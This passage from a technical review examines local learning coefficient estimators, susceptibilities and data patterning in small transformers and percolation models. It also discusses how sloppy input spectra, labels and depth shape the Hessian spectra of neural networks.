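The estimator still returns a number. For one weight whose new loss has slope g and curvature h at w∗, a calculation like the earlier one for quadratic losses gives

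estimated λ = ½ nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβ)²g²(½nβh + γ)/(nβh + γ)².

The first term is the usual contribution of a curved direction, and the second appears because the sampler drifts downhill. Wang and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 200. If x₂ has variance 1 and the labels are still 3x₁, then g = 0.7 and h = 1. The terms are then 0.07 and 1.79, and the estimate is −1.73, even though a true learning coefficient cannot be negative.

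Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check whether the weights are at a minimum, and that the weights are unlikely to be at one in the intermediate checkpoints where they make most of their estimates. They do not correct for this, but rely on the order of the estimates rather than their values, and check their conclusions with other methods. This is reasonable when the slopes are small, but a large slope could change the order as well as the values. Bushnaq and colleagues' behavioural loss would avoid the problem, because the trained weights minimise it on any inputs, though it ignores whether the outputs are correct.

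### How attention heads separate during training

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to a transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks. The model was trained for about 50,000 steps to predict text from a filtered part of the Pile. They refer to each head by its layer and number, both counted from 0, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

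To find out what each head does without using the LLC, they replaced its output with the average output and found the 1,000 token predictions that worsened most. The first layer has two previous-token heads and one current-token head, named after the position they attend to. The second layer has two induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The other eleven heads are multigram heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, usually three or four long.

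The weight-refined LLCs of the heads follow similar curves early in training and then separate. Heads of the same type have curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times, and automatic clustering of the curves recovers the types. Among the second-layer heads, those with higher final values memorise more multigrams. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, have lower values. We would expect this if the weight-refined LLC measures how much information a head's weights contain.

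The clustering alone is weak evidence, because each layer has only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. Clusters fitted to this network also sorted the heads of three networks trained from other random seeds, which is more convincing, though there were a few errors. In one network a previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out.

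The researchers then measured refined LLCs on code from GitHub, where the second-layer multigram heads had low values and the induction heads had high ones. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly equal values on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. This suggested that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. Removing each head in turn supported this, because the predictions that relied on 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that relied on 1:7. The curves on code also indicated that 1:6 developed several thousand steps later than 1:7, and removing the heads at different checkpoints confirmed the order.

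### A circuit for nested brackets

The chosen data can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams, and measured how far the two-layer network's predictions were from the one-layer model's. LLCs refined using this comparison should reflect how much information about simple multigrams each head encodes.

Early in training, these values were close to those for ordinary text. They began to fall below them at about the time the previous-token heads formed. The decline was easy to explain in heads that were taking on other roles, but it also occurred in the first-layer multigram heads, which still affected multigram predictions at the end of training. The researchers hypothesized that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to help the second layer with more complex ones.

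Several other results support this. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, removing it mainly harmed predictions of closing brackets, which head 1:5 also specialises in. The researchers replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to 1:5. This worsened predictions of nested brackets, starting at about the point in training that the hypothesis predicted, but the effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training. The two groups of heads also became more strongly connected during the same period, according to a separate measure computed from the weights.

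The refined LLC was useful here mainly for showing where to look for the circuit. The evidence that the circuit exists comes from the interventions, which do not depend on the sampler or on the weights being at a minimum.

Wang and colleagues also compared the refined LLC with simpler measures. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues separated some types of heads, but its curves were noisier and it was inconclusive on code. Their estimates of the Hessian's rank were unreliable. A less computationally demanding method replaced each head's output with its output on another input and recorded the rise in loss. At the end of training, this method ranked the heads in almost the same order as the refined LLC. The refined LLC distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, whereas the replacement method better revealed the unusual early role of head 0:0.

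With these sampler settings, Chen and Murfet's theorem about insensitivity to small patterns requires every Hessian eigenvalue to be below about 6.7. The largest eigenvalue in this small transformer reached about 5,000 during training, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these estimates.

### Susceptibilities

Measuring an LLC on each dataset requires a separate sampling run. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking how an average over nearby weights would change if the data shifted slightly. If a fraction t of the data comes from q′ and the rest from q, the loss is L + tΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L.

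Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩ₜ be its average under the sampler's distribution for the mixed data. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ₜ with respect to t, at t = 0.

The average is a ratio of two integrals over the weights, with φ(w)exp(−nβ(L + tΔL)) in the numerator and the same exponential alone in the denominator, both multiplied by the prior. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL. The quotient rule then gives a derivative of −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), with both averages taken at t = 0, and therefore

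χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

This covariance uses only samples from the original distribution, so after one sampling run, a researcher can evaluate the loss on many other datasets at the same sampled weights. Each dataset can be as small as a single token in its context.

For a component such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues define φ as the increase in the original loss when only that component's weights change. Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives the estimated weight-refined LLC, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC.

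The connection is looser than this phrase suggests. As the data shifts, the sampler's distribution changes, but so does the loss that the data-refined LLC averages. For the whole network, the derivative of the estimate includes both effects:

derivative of estimated λ = nβ(⟨ΔL⟩ − ΔL(w∗)) + (nβ)²χ.

Suppose w∗ is a minimum on both datasets and a direction has curvature h on the original data and h′ on the new data. Then

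χ = −h(h′ − h) / 2(nβh + γ)²,

whereas the derivative of the estimated LLC is

nβγ(h′ − h) / 2(nβh + γ)².

If the loss on the new data curves more strongly along this direction, the susceptibility is negative but the estimated LLC rises. A direction that is flat on the training data has h = 0, so its susceptibility is zero however strongly the loss on the new data curves along it. In the two-weight model, shifting the data so that x₂ varies raises the data-refined LLC, but the whole-network susceptibility of the original loss is zero. Susceptibilities of this kind therefore cannot detect weights that are free because of missing inputs.

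Measurements against a chosen set of data can show which parts of a network respond to which patterns. Baker and colleagues studied the same transformer as Wang and colleagues. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several subsets of the Pile, including legal text, code and emails, and computed a susceptibility for every pairing of token and head. They then standardised the values for each head and interpreted a negative value as the head promoting the token and a positive value as the head suppressing it. When the value is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely.

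A principal component analysis of these values gave a first component that was nearly the same for every head. This component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. Some of this uniformity may come from the estimator, which combines samples in which only one head moves with samples in which the whole network moves. The whole-network samples vary from token to token in the same way for every head.

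The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the induction circuit (the two induction heads and the previous-token and current-token heads that feed into them) from the other heads. This separation is unlikely to be noise, because it appeared in all four networks trained from different seeds. The third component included the bracket-matching heads, though less cleanly.

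### Choosing data to change what a network learns

If susceptibilities show how changes in data affect a network's structure, one can also work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. This is the subject of Wang and Murfet's *Patterning*. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row for each measured quantity and one column for each possible change to the data. A small change dh in the data weights should then change the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant. To achieve a desired change dμ, they use the smallest change in the data that produces it,

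dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix.

Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit. They scored training tokens by the second principal component of the susceptibilities, gave the tokens most strongly associated with induction a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, and trained four networks for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier than normal, and there were often three instead of one or two. The susceptibilities identified the right tokens without anyone labelling them, although the susceptibilities came from a network that already had the circuit. This is more informative than the result for weight 0, because a network can be expected not to learn a pattern missing from its loss.

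The bracket experiment is a harder test because it requires steering between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Nested checks whether the brackets are properly nested, while Equal-Count only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both fit because the training data leaves out every sequence with equal counts and improper nesting. The network is then tested on these omitted sequences, scoring near 1 if it has learned Nested and rejects them, and near 0 if it has learned Equal-Count and accepts them.

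Wang and Murfet wanted to lower the LLC of one solution and raise that of the other. With two rows in the matrix, the pseudoinverse has a simple form. If the rows are orthogonal and have equal length, the best weight for each training example is proportional to its susceptibility at one solution minus its susceptibility at the other. They computed these differences with 30 trained networks and found two kinds of sequence that stood out:

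- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They had high susceptibility in Nested networks.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of either kind and contain long stretches where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. They had high susceptibility in Equal-Count networks.

They generated more sequences of each kind, added them to the training data to make two new datasets, and measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on both. Then they trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data.

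| Training data | Change in LLC of existing networks | Mean score of new networks on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested sequences | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal sequences | Falls for both, more for Nested | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost nested data made Nested more complex relative to Equal-Count, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal data was expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but it lowered the LLCs of both Equal-Count and Nested. The gap between the two LLCs still changed in favour of Nested, and the new networks also shifted towards learning Nested.

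Wang and Murfet suggest that the mismatch may arise because susceptibilities describe infinitesimal changes in the data and these changes were large. Another possible cause is the term that susceptibilities leave out, which can have the opposite sign. In both cases, however, the new networks moved in the direction predicted from the measured gap between the LLCs. The problem with minima is also less serious here than for language models, because both algorithms classify the added sequences correctly.

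This is the best evidence so far that data can affect what a network learns through the LLC, but it does not establish the LLC as the cause. The added sequences also change the gradients from the first step of training, and they might favour one algorithm because that algorithm learns to classify them faster. There are only two modified datasets, so a different explanation could fit both results.

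### A test on percolating lattices

The two bracket datasets came from the group that developed the method. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a different kind of problem in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 lattices. Each site is occupied with probability p and otherwise empty, but the data includes only lattices that percolate, meaning that a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from the bottom row to the top. During training, p varied evenly between 0.35 and 0.6.

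Here the change in the data is a change in p, instead of a mixture with another dataset. If K is the number of occupied sites in a lattice x, then raising p changes the probability of x at a rate of q(x)(K − E[K])/(p(1 − p)). The average loss therefore changes at a rate of Cov(K, ℓ)/(p(1 − p)), where ℓ is the loss on one lattice and the covariance runs over lattices. Substituting this rate for ΔL gives

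χ(p) = −Cov(φ, Cov(K, ℓ)) / (p(1 − p)),

where the outer covariance runs over sampled weights. They took φ to be the network's loss on lattices with the same p.

This total susceptibility was negative for small p, positive for large p and close to zero near p = 0.475, the middle of the training range. It moved toward zero at every p during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the network becoming calibrated across the range of p, from which little can be learned about percolation itself. Most sites in a lattice do not affect whether it percolates, and these sites account for most of the loss.

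They therefore introduced masked susceptibilities, which replace ℓ with the loss at critical sites alone. The transformer reads a lattice row by row from the bottom. A site is critical if, given the sites already read, it must be occupied for the lattice to percolate. This is the case when the lattice does not percolate with that site empty and every later site filled. The paper's appendix gives the opposite criterion, which appears to be a slip.

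The masked susceptibility was positive for every p and largest for small p. A positive value means that lowering p reduces the average loss, here through the predictions at critical sites. The researchers predicted that a network would learn percolation more easily from data with smaller p.

To check this, they retrained the network on data that favoured small or large values of p. They then gave each network the bottom eight rows of a lattice, had it generate the other eight, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained mostly on small p learned to build tall clusters sooner, and those trained mostly on large p learned more slowly. Part of the reason may be that sparse lattices have more critical sites, which would make the prediction less surprising.

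Simpler measures predicted the result less clearly than susceptibilities did. The ordinary loss did not rise or fall steadily with p, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The best of these measures was the dot product between the gradient of the loss at a given p and the gradient at critical sites, which ranked the values of p consistently but changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. A researcher might have guessed the right data from this dot product, which takes less compute, so the advantage of susceptibilities is modest here.

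In a second experiment, the network predicted the motion of 64 colliding particles. This system had no natural parameter like p, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by giving more weight to states with larger total collision forces. The attention heads' susceptibility changed from positive to negative at the point in training when the error on colliding particles dropped. The whole network's susceptibility showed no such change. Both systems are synthetic, and the researchers did not systematically test how much the results depend on the sampler's settings.

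### When the chosen data is narrow

A low data-refined LLC may mean only that the chosen data is narrow. In the earlier linear regression, narrowing the inputs from 100 dimensions to 20 lowered the coefficient from 500 to 100. The weights can be identical in both cases, so the drop is not evidence of what the model learned.

The objection applies to some of Wang and colleagues' own measurements. For the whole transformer, they found the highest LLC on abstracts of mathematics papers, followed by computer science, physics and economics. They did not find this order surprising, but it has several possible explanations. The mathematics abstracts might contain more varied token sequences, or the network might fit them less well. The ranking alone is not enough to determine how much the network knows about each subject.

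Comparing several heads on one dataset is safer. All heads in a layer read the same activations. If these span r of d dimensions, the missing dimensions leave m(d − r) free directions in each of a head's query, key and value matrices, where m is the width of a head. This number is the same for every head in the layer, so it cannot by itself explain why one head has a higher coefficient than another. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because their heads read different activations. Even within a layer, the free directions can overlap with each head's redundancy to different degrees, as they did between the layers of the linear network.

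A head can have a low value on one dataset without being simple. The second-layer multigram heads had low values on code, but on ordinary text they held more information than the induction heads. Their low values on code show that they matter less for predicting code.

For the same reason, it is safe to compare two networks of the same design on one dataset, so the objection largely doesn't apply to the bracket experiment. The almost nested sequences raised the LLC of Nested networks but barely changed that of Equal-Count networks. A change in the richness of the data alone should have affected both. We can also compare one network at different stages of training on fixed data, though the activations that reach its later layers will have changed.

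Comparing one head's coefficient across datasets of different richness is unreliable. If a multigram head has a lower coefficient on code than on the Pile, the head may be specialised for ordinary prose, or the code may contain fewer kinds of text.

A higher estimate on narrower data is more informative, though not about the exact coefficient. Suppose a fraction a of the Pile is code like the chosen sample. The behavioural loss on the Pile is then at least a times the loss on code, so any weights with a loss below ε on the Pile have a loss below ε/a on code. The low-loss volume on the Pile at threshold ε is therefore no larger than the volume on code at ε/a, and the exact coefficient on the Pile is at least as high as on code. Yet Wang and colleagues' estimates for the induction heads were higher on code. If their code resembles the code in the Pile, the most likely explanation is that the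 estimator responds to how often a pattern occurs. Repeated names and syntax are common in code, so the weights that handle repetition have higher curvature there. The estimates would then still be useful as a measure of how much the model uses a head on the chosen data.

One can also compare how coefficients change between datasets instead of comparing their levels. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly equal coefficients on the Pile but different ones on code. Narrower data would tend to lower both coefficients, so it does not easily explain the difference on code unless it affects the two heads differently. Separate evidence from removing each head makes specialisation the better explanation.

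Baker and colleagues warn against comparing the magnitudes of susceptibilities across different changes in the data, because the scale of each change is arbitrary. A dataset that differs greatly from the training data can produce large susceptibilities in every head. Comparing different heads under the same change avoids this problem.

The percolation study compares different distributions, but they all have the same support, because every percolating lattice has a positive probability at every p between 0 and 1. Missing inputs therefore can't leave a weight free at one of these values of p and constrained at another, and the exact coefficient under the behavioural loss is the same at all of them. The differences that Hitchcock and colleagues measured must come from how often each kind of lattice occurs.

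## The view that the flatness comes from the data's own spectrum

Changing how often inputs occur, or how much they vary, can change the curvature of the loss without making any direction exactly flat. Natural inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that this pattern carries over to the loss landscape, causing much of the near-flatness in trained networks and limiting a network's effective capacity whatever algorithm it learns.

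### Sloppy inputs

The eigenvalues of the input second-moment matrix Σ measure how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that in typical classification datasets these eigenvalues drop sharply at first, followed by many small ones spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. They call such a spectrum sloppy. In an idealised version, the i-th eigenvalue is s₁e^(−c(i−1)), and a larger slope c means sloppier data.

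The word "sloppy" comes from systems biology, where researchers fitted models with many unknown reaction rates to experimental data. They could change some combinations of rates by orders of magnitude and the model would still fit. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, show sloppy spectra in the pixels of CIFAR10 images, in sound recordings and in text. The text result is less direct, because they represented the text by the activations of BERT, a trained language model. We would expect this pattern in images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so broad areas of light and dark account for most of the variation and fine detail for little.

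### Inheritance in a linear model

For the linear regression y = Wx with K outputs and half the mean squared error as the loss, the Hessian is

H = I_K ⊗ Σ,

a block-diagonal matrix with one copy of Σ for each output. Every eigenvalue of Σ therefore appears K times in H. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues, and if the inputs are sloppy, so is the Hessian. Neither the weights nor the labels appear in H.

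Even a second linear layer complicates this. If the network computes BAx, the Hessian block for A is BᵀB ⊗ Σ at the best fit, and the block for B is I_K ⊗ AΣAᵀ. Both blocks still depend on the input spectrum, but they also depend on the learned weights, which in turn depend on the labels.

### Inheritance in deep networks

Yang and colleagues measured the same quantities in nonlinear networks. In a residual network trained on CIFAR10, the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix and the second-moment matrices of the hidden activations all had sloppy spectra resembling that of the inputs. On MNIST, however, the slope of the Hessian's spectrum mirrored that of the data but the Fisher matrix's slope was quite different, as Mao (2025) reports in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

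Yang and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first bounds the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, and of the main part of the Hessian, by a constant times the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. The constant depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, and Mao acknowledges that the bound looks very loose for trained networks. The bound limits only the total curvature, so it also can't explain the shape of the spectrum.

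The second theorem does concern the shape. It uses the fact that the gradient for each weight is a sensitivity times an activation. In the first layer, the activations are the components of x. If the squared length ‖δ‖² of the vector of sensitivities never exceeds B, the second-moment matrix of the gradient is at most B(I_h ⊗ Σ), where h is the number of hidden units. Its eigenvalues, in order, are then at most B times those of Σ, with each eigenvalue of Σ repeated h times. The same bound holds for later layers, with their input activations in place of x.

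This upper bound is good support for inheritance in the first layer. It rules out a curvature spectrum that decays much more slowly than the inputs allow, but the spectrum could still decay faster for some other reason. With 600 hidden units, the bound gives the same limit for the 600 largest eigenvalues, so it doesn't explain why only a few are large. For later layers, one also has to show that sloppy inputs produce sloppy activations. Yang and colleagues observed this in experiments, but Mao's thesis argues for it mathematically only in special cases, such as infinitely wide networks with bounded weights.

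### Changing the slope of the inputs

To test the link directly, Yang and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data, which Mao's thesis describes in detail. The inputs were 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose covariance eigenvalues fell exponentially with slope c. The researchers kept the total variance roughly constant across datasets and labelled the inputs with a randomly initialised "teacher" network.

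At c = 0.001, the largest input eigenvalue is only 1.2 times the smallest. The trained network's Hessian and Fisher spectra still dropped sharply after about the first 100 eigenvalues, but they were flat beyond that. At c = 0.1, where the input eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 400 million, the Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues fell by about three orders of magnitude. This is the best evidence that these spectra inherit their shape from the data in nonlinear networks, because the researchers controlled the input spectrum, though the initial drop at c = 0.001 must have another cause.

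Networks trained on the less sloppy data also generalised worse, even though all fitted the training set perfectly. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that sloppy inputs help generalisation. But the slope also changes the difficulty of the task. The first 10 input directions account for over 99% of the variance at c = 0.5, compared with about 5% at c = 0.001. The teacher's labels depend mainly on directions in which the inputs vary, so a student network trained on the sloppy data has far fewer relevant directions to learn.

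### From small curvature to limited capacity

To connect curvature with capacity, Yang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data of weights drawn at random from a distribution Q. If P is a prior distribution chosen without looking at the n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a small number, not the sensitivities above),

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q, P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

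Here KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. They take both distributions to be Gaussian, with Q centred on the trained weights. If P has precision ε (one over its variance) in every direction, the best precision for Q along a direction of curvature hᵢ is

2(n − 1)hᵢ + ε.

In directions where the curvature is small, Q can be almost as wide as the prior, so these directions add almost nothing to the divergence. A network with a sloppy Hessian has many such directions, so its bound can be low even if it has far more weights than training examples.

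For a network with 600 hidden units that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bound on the error is 0.32, and the measured test error of the random weights is about 0.09. The bound is useful because guessing would give an error of about 0.5. It is weaker than the 0.161 that Dziugaite and Roy obtained by numerical optimisation in 2017, but it comes from a formula. Yang and colleagues also define the effective dimension as the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are at least ε/(2(n − 1)). A larger network with about 800,000 weights has an effective dimension of 2,429, about 0.3% of the number of weights.

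This calculation is closely related to the learning coefficient. Q is proportional to exp(−2(n − 1) × loss) times a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which is the distribution that the LLC estimator samples from, with nβ = 2(n − 1) and γ = ε. The effective dimension counts a direction fully once its curvature reaches γ/(nβ). At that curvature, the estimator gives the direction half of its exact contribution. *Learning Capacity* (2023), also from Chaudhari's group, measures capacity as −N² times the derivative of U, where N is the number of examples and U is in effect the expected loss on a new example. It also links this capacity to the PAC-Bayes bound. If U exceeds its limit by λ/N, as singular learning theory predicts for Bayesian learning, the capacity is exactly λ.

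The bound supports the step from small curvature to limited capacity, but it does not show where the small curvature came from, because it uses the Hessian of the trained network, which also includes flatness from symmetry and redundancy. In the abstract for a talk that the University of Minnesota lists as *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Chaudhari makes the stronger claim that only an exponentially small subset of models fits a sloppy task. The input spectrum alone cannot restrict a network this much, because large networks can also fit the same images with random labels.

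### Data, initial weights and training time

The 2025 analysis by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues concerns the path of a network's predictions during training. It grew out of their 2023 experiment in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 network configurations on CIFAR10, varying the architecture, optimiser and initial weights, and recorded the predictions about 70 times in each run. Each recorded set of predictions on the training set is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between these points, and 50 dimensions captured 98%.

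The weights did not lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so this result is only indirectly about the loss landscape. It is relevant because moving the weights along a weakly curved direction hardly changes the predictions.

To explain the result, the 2025 analysis replaces the deep network with linear regression on n examples. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, and the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix fall exactly exponentially with slope c.
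- The true weights are random with variance σ∗², and the initial weights are random with variance σ_w².
- Gradient descent runs for T steps with a small enough learning rate α.

The correlation matrix here compares examples with each other, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Σ. Let r be the vector of prediction errors on the training examples. Each training step multiplies the component of r along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αsᵢ, so the errors shrink quickly in directions with large eigenvalues and slowly in the others. The researchers then apply principal component analysis to the points along many training runs.

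The true labels determine the largest components of the result. The researchers prove that the label contribution falls geometrically from one component to the next, at a rate that doesn't depend on training time. Surprisingly, their bound falls more slowly for sloppier inputs. With 50 examples, the bound falls by a factor of about 4 every two components at c = 0.1, but only about 1.5 at c = 0.5.

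The spread of initial weights determines the smaller components. It contributes about equally in every direction the model has learned, and much less in the rest. The number of learned directions is roughly ln(2Tα)/c. For 2Tα = 100, this is 23 at c = 0.2 and 9 at c = 0.5. Sloppy inputs therefore keep this contribution low-dimensional, and its dimension grows only logarithmically with training time.

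Mao and colleagues find that the importance of the data, the initial weights and the training time each depends on the other two. When the true weights are much larger than the initial ones, the runs are low-dimensional for most values of the slope c and most training times. In a region where σ∗/σ_w is above about 9, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance. When the initial weights are more spread out, the slope matters much more, and data with a small c give high-dimensional runs at every training time. So the dimension of the training runs depends on more than the inputs, even in a linear model, where the inputs alone determine the curvature.

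### Low-dimensional training without sloppy inputs

The 2023 paper includes a control experiment with nearly isotropic inputs, which vary about equally in every direction. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks to match a teacher's labels on 200-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with c = 0.001 for the nearly isotropic data and c = 0.5 for the sloppy data. The training runs were low-dimensional in both cases. Ten dimensions captured 87% of the structure according to the main text and 99% according to the appendix. When the networks started from similar predictions, the figure was slightly lower for sloppy inputs than for nearly isotropic ones.

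Low-dimensional training is not evidence of sloppy inputs, because it can also occur without them. In linear regression, if every eigenvalue equals s, each step multiplies the whole error vector by 1 − αs, so the predictions move in a straight line from their initial values to the labels. Runs that start from nearly the same predictions, as they do with small initial weights, follow nearly the same line.

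The input spectrum had a clearer effect when the networks started from ten very different sets of predictions. With sloppy inputs, the runs converged quickly, and three dimensions captured more of the structure than with isotropic inputs. The researchers conclude that the data's spectrum and the common starting point both contribute.

The curvature can also be sloppy when the inputs are not. The 2025 analysis gives the example of a smooth function of a single input between −1 and 1. The second-moment matrix is a single number, so it can't be sloppy, but the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix can still fall geometrically because the powers x, x², x³ and so on, from which one can build the function, become hard to tell apart on that interval.

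Depth can also produce an unbalanced Hessian spectrum. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) describes inheritance from the data covariance as the common explanation and argues that depth is the cause. A linear example makes this plausible. Suppose a network has five layers with aligned singular vectors, and each layer has singular values 2 and 1. The curvature for one layer depends on the squared singular values of the other four, so it ranges from 1 to 2⁸ = 256 even when the inputs are isotropic. The paper leaves out zero eigenvalues, so its argument does not cover exactly flat directions.

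### Random inputs and random labels

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) made an early comparison between natural and random inputs in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. They computed exact Hessians for small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, then repeated the calculation with random patterns in place of the images. The spectra differed clearly both before and after training. They also tested networks with 18 to 434 weights on two clusters of points in the plane. All of these networks had two isolated large eigenvalues, and increasing the network size only added eigenvalues near zero. They concluded that the large eigenvalues depend on the data, while the number near zero depends on the size of the network.

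This conclusion limits the spectral view because it attributes most near-flat directions to excess weights, but it understates the role of the data on MNIST. In a network with 10 hidden units, the 65 pixels that are blank in every image create 650 exactly flat directions, equal to 8% of the network's 7,960 weights, while random patterns that vary in every pixel create none. The histograms also group all eigenvalues near zero together, so they can't show whether those eigenvalues are sloppy.

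Changing the labels while keeping the inputs fixed is a more direct test, because it would not change the Hessian in linear regression. In Mao's thesis, the Fisher spectrum of a network trained on MNIST became less sloppy, with larger top eigenvalues, as the fraction of random labels rose from 0 to 60%. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, to perfect accuracy on CIFAR10. Training on the correct labels moved eigenvalues from the middle of the Fisher spectrum into a long tail of small values, whereas training on randomly permuted labels increased the number of moderate and large eigenvalues.

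Both experiments show that the inputs alone do not determine the spectrum of a trained nonlinear network. Part of the difference may come from the network's confidence. A network may be more confident when the labels follow a pattern, and with the usual classification loss, curvature shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

### As many stiff directions as classes

Bauer and colleagues also found that the number of stiff directions, those with unusually large curvature, equals the number of classes, which is 10 for CIFAR10. Nothing in the spectrum of the images singles out 10, which suggests that the stiff directions come from the labels. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), by Vardan Papyan, traces the large eigenvalues to the average gradient of each class.

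The main part of the Hessian is a second-moment matrix of gradients. We can split it into the variation within each class and a sum over classes, Σ_k p_k μ_kμ_kᵀ, where p_k is the frequency of class k and μ_k is its average gradient. The sum has rank at most the number of classes. If gradients are similar within a class and differ between classes, the sum dominates and produces one large eigenvalue per class.

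The count is not always exact. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) expected nine clearly separated eigenvalues and a smaller tenth in a ResNet-50 with ten classes, but found only eight, with a ninth near zero. The result comes from a single run of an approximate method on 128 samples.

The number of classes is also the number of outputs, so the count of large eigenvalues is weaker evidence about the labels. In linear regression, each eigenvalue of Σ appears in the Hessian once per output. If the inputs have one dominant eigenvalue, for example because their average is far from zero, the Hessian has exactly K large eigenvalues whatever the labels are. The two clusters of Sagun and colleagues also fit this explanation, since their centres lie on one line and there are two outputs.

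*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) uses averages of gradients to approximate the stiff directions and predict the sizes of their eigenvalues, without computing eigenvectors. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the Hessian eigenvalues of linear networks of any depth. For classification with a squared loss, they find that the largest curvature at the solution is directly related to the share of examples in the most common class. Labels therefore affect the stiff directions, although the match between the number of stiff directions and the number of classes would not show this by itself.

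### Many small eigenvalues, no zero ones

A sloppy spectrum need not contain any zero eigenvalues. Without them, the inputs span every dimension, so the exact learning coefficient for linear regression is half the number of weights, the same as for isotropic inputs.

The estimated coefficient can be much lower, because the pull toward w∗ keeps directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) from contributing much to it. The table applies the quadratic formula for the estimator to linear regression with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The largest eigenvalue is 1 in every row.

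| Eigenvalues of Σ | Smallest eigenvalue | Exact λ | Estimate with γ/(nβ) = 0.01 | Estimate with γ/(nβ) = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 500 | 495 | 500 |
| Sloppy, c = 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 233 | 444 |
| Sloppy, c = 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 | 118 | 233 |
| 20 equal to 1, 80 equal to 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

In the first column of estimates, sloppy inputs with c = 0.2 have almost the same estimate as inputs that span only 20 dimensions, although the exact coefficients are 500 and 100, respectively. Reducing γ/(nβ) a hundredfold nearly doubles the estimate for the sloppy inputs but hardly changes the one for the 20-dimensional inputs.

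Bauer and colleagues also find that the coefficient does not depend on the slope when only the loss constrains the weights. If there are d weights and all the eigenvalues are positive, the average loss at temperature T is dT/2 above its minimum. Since T corresponds to 1/(nβ) in the estimator, the coefficient is d/2.

Mao similarly points out that the effective dimension approaches the total number of weights as n grows. This holds only if no eigenvalue is exactly zero. In the MNIST network with 800,000 weights, the 39,000 first-layer weights connected to the 65 blank pixels don't count toward the effective dimension, however large n becomes. Real data can thus have both a sloppy spectrum and missing dimensions, but only the missing dimensions can lower the exact coefficient in linear regression.

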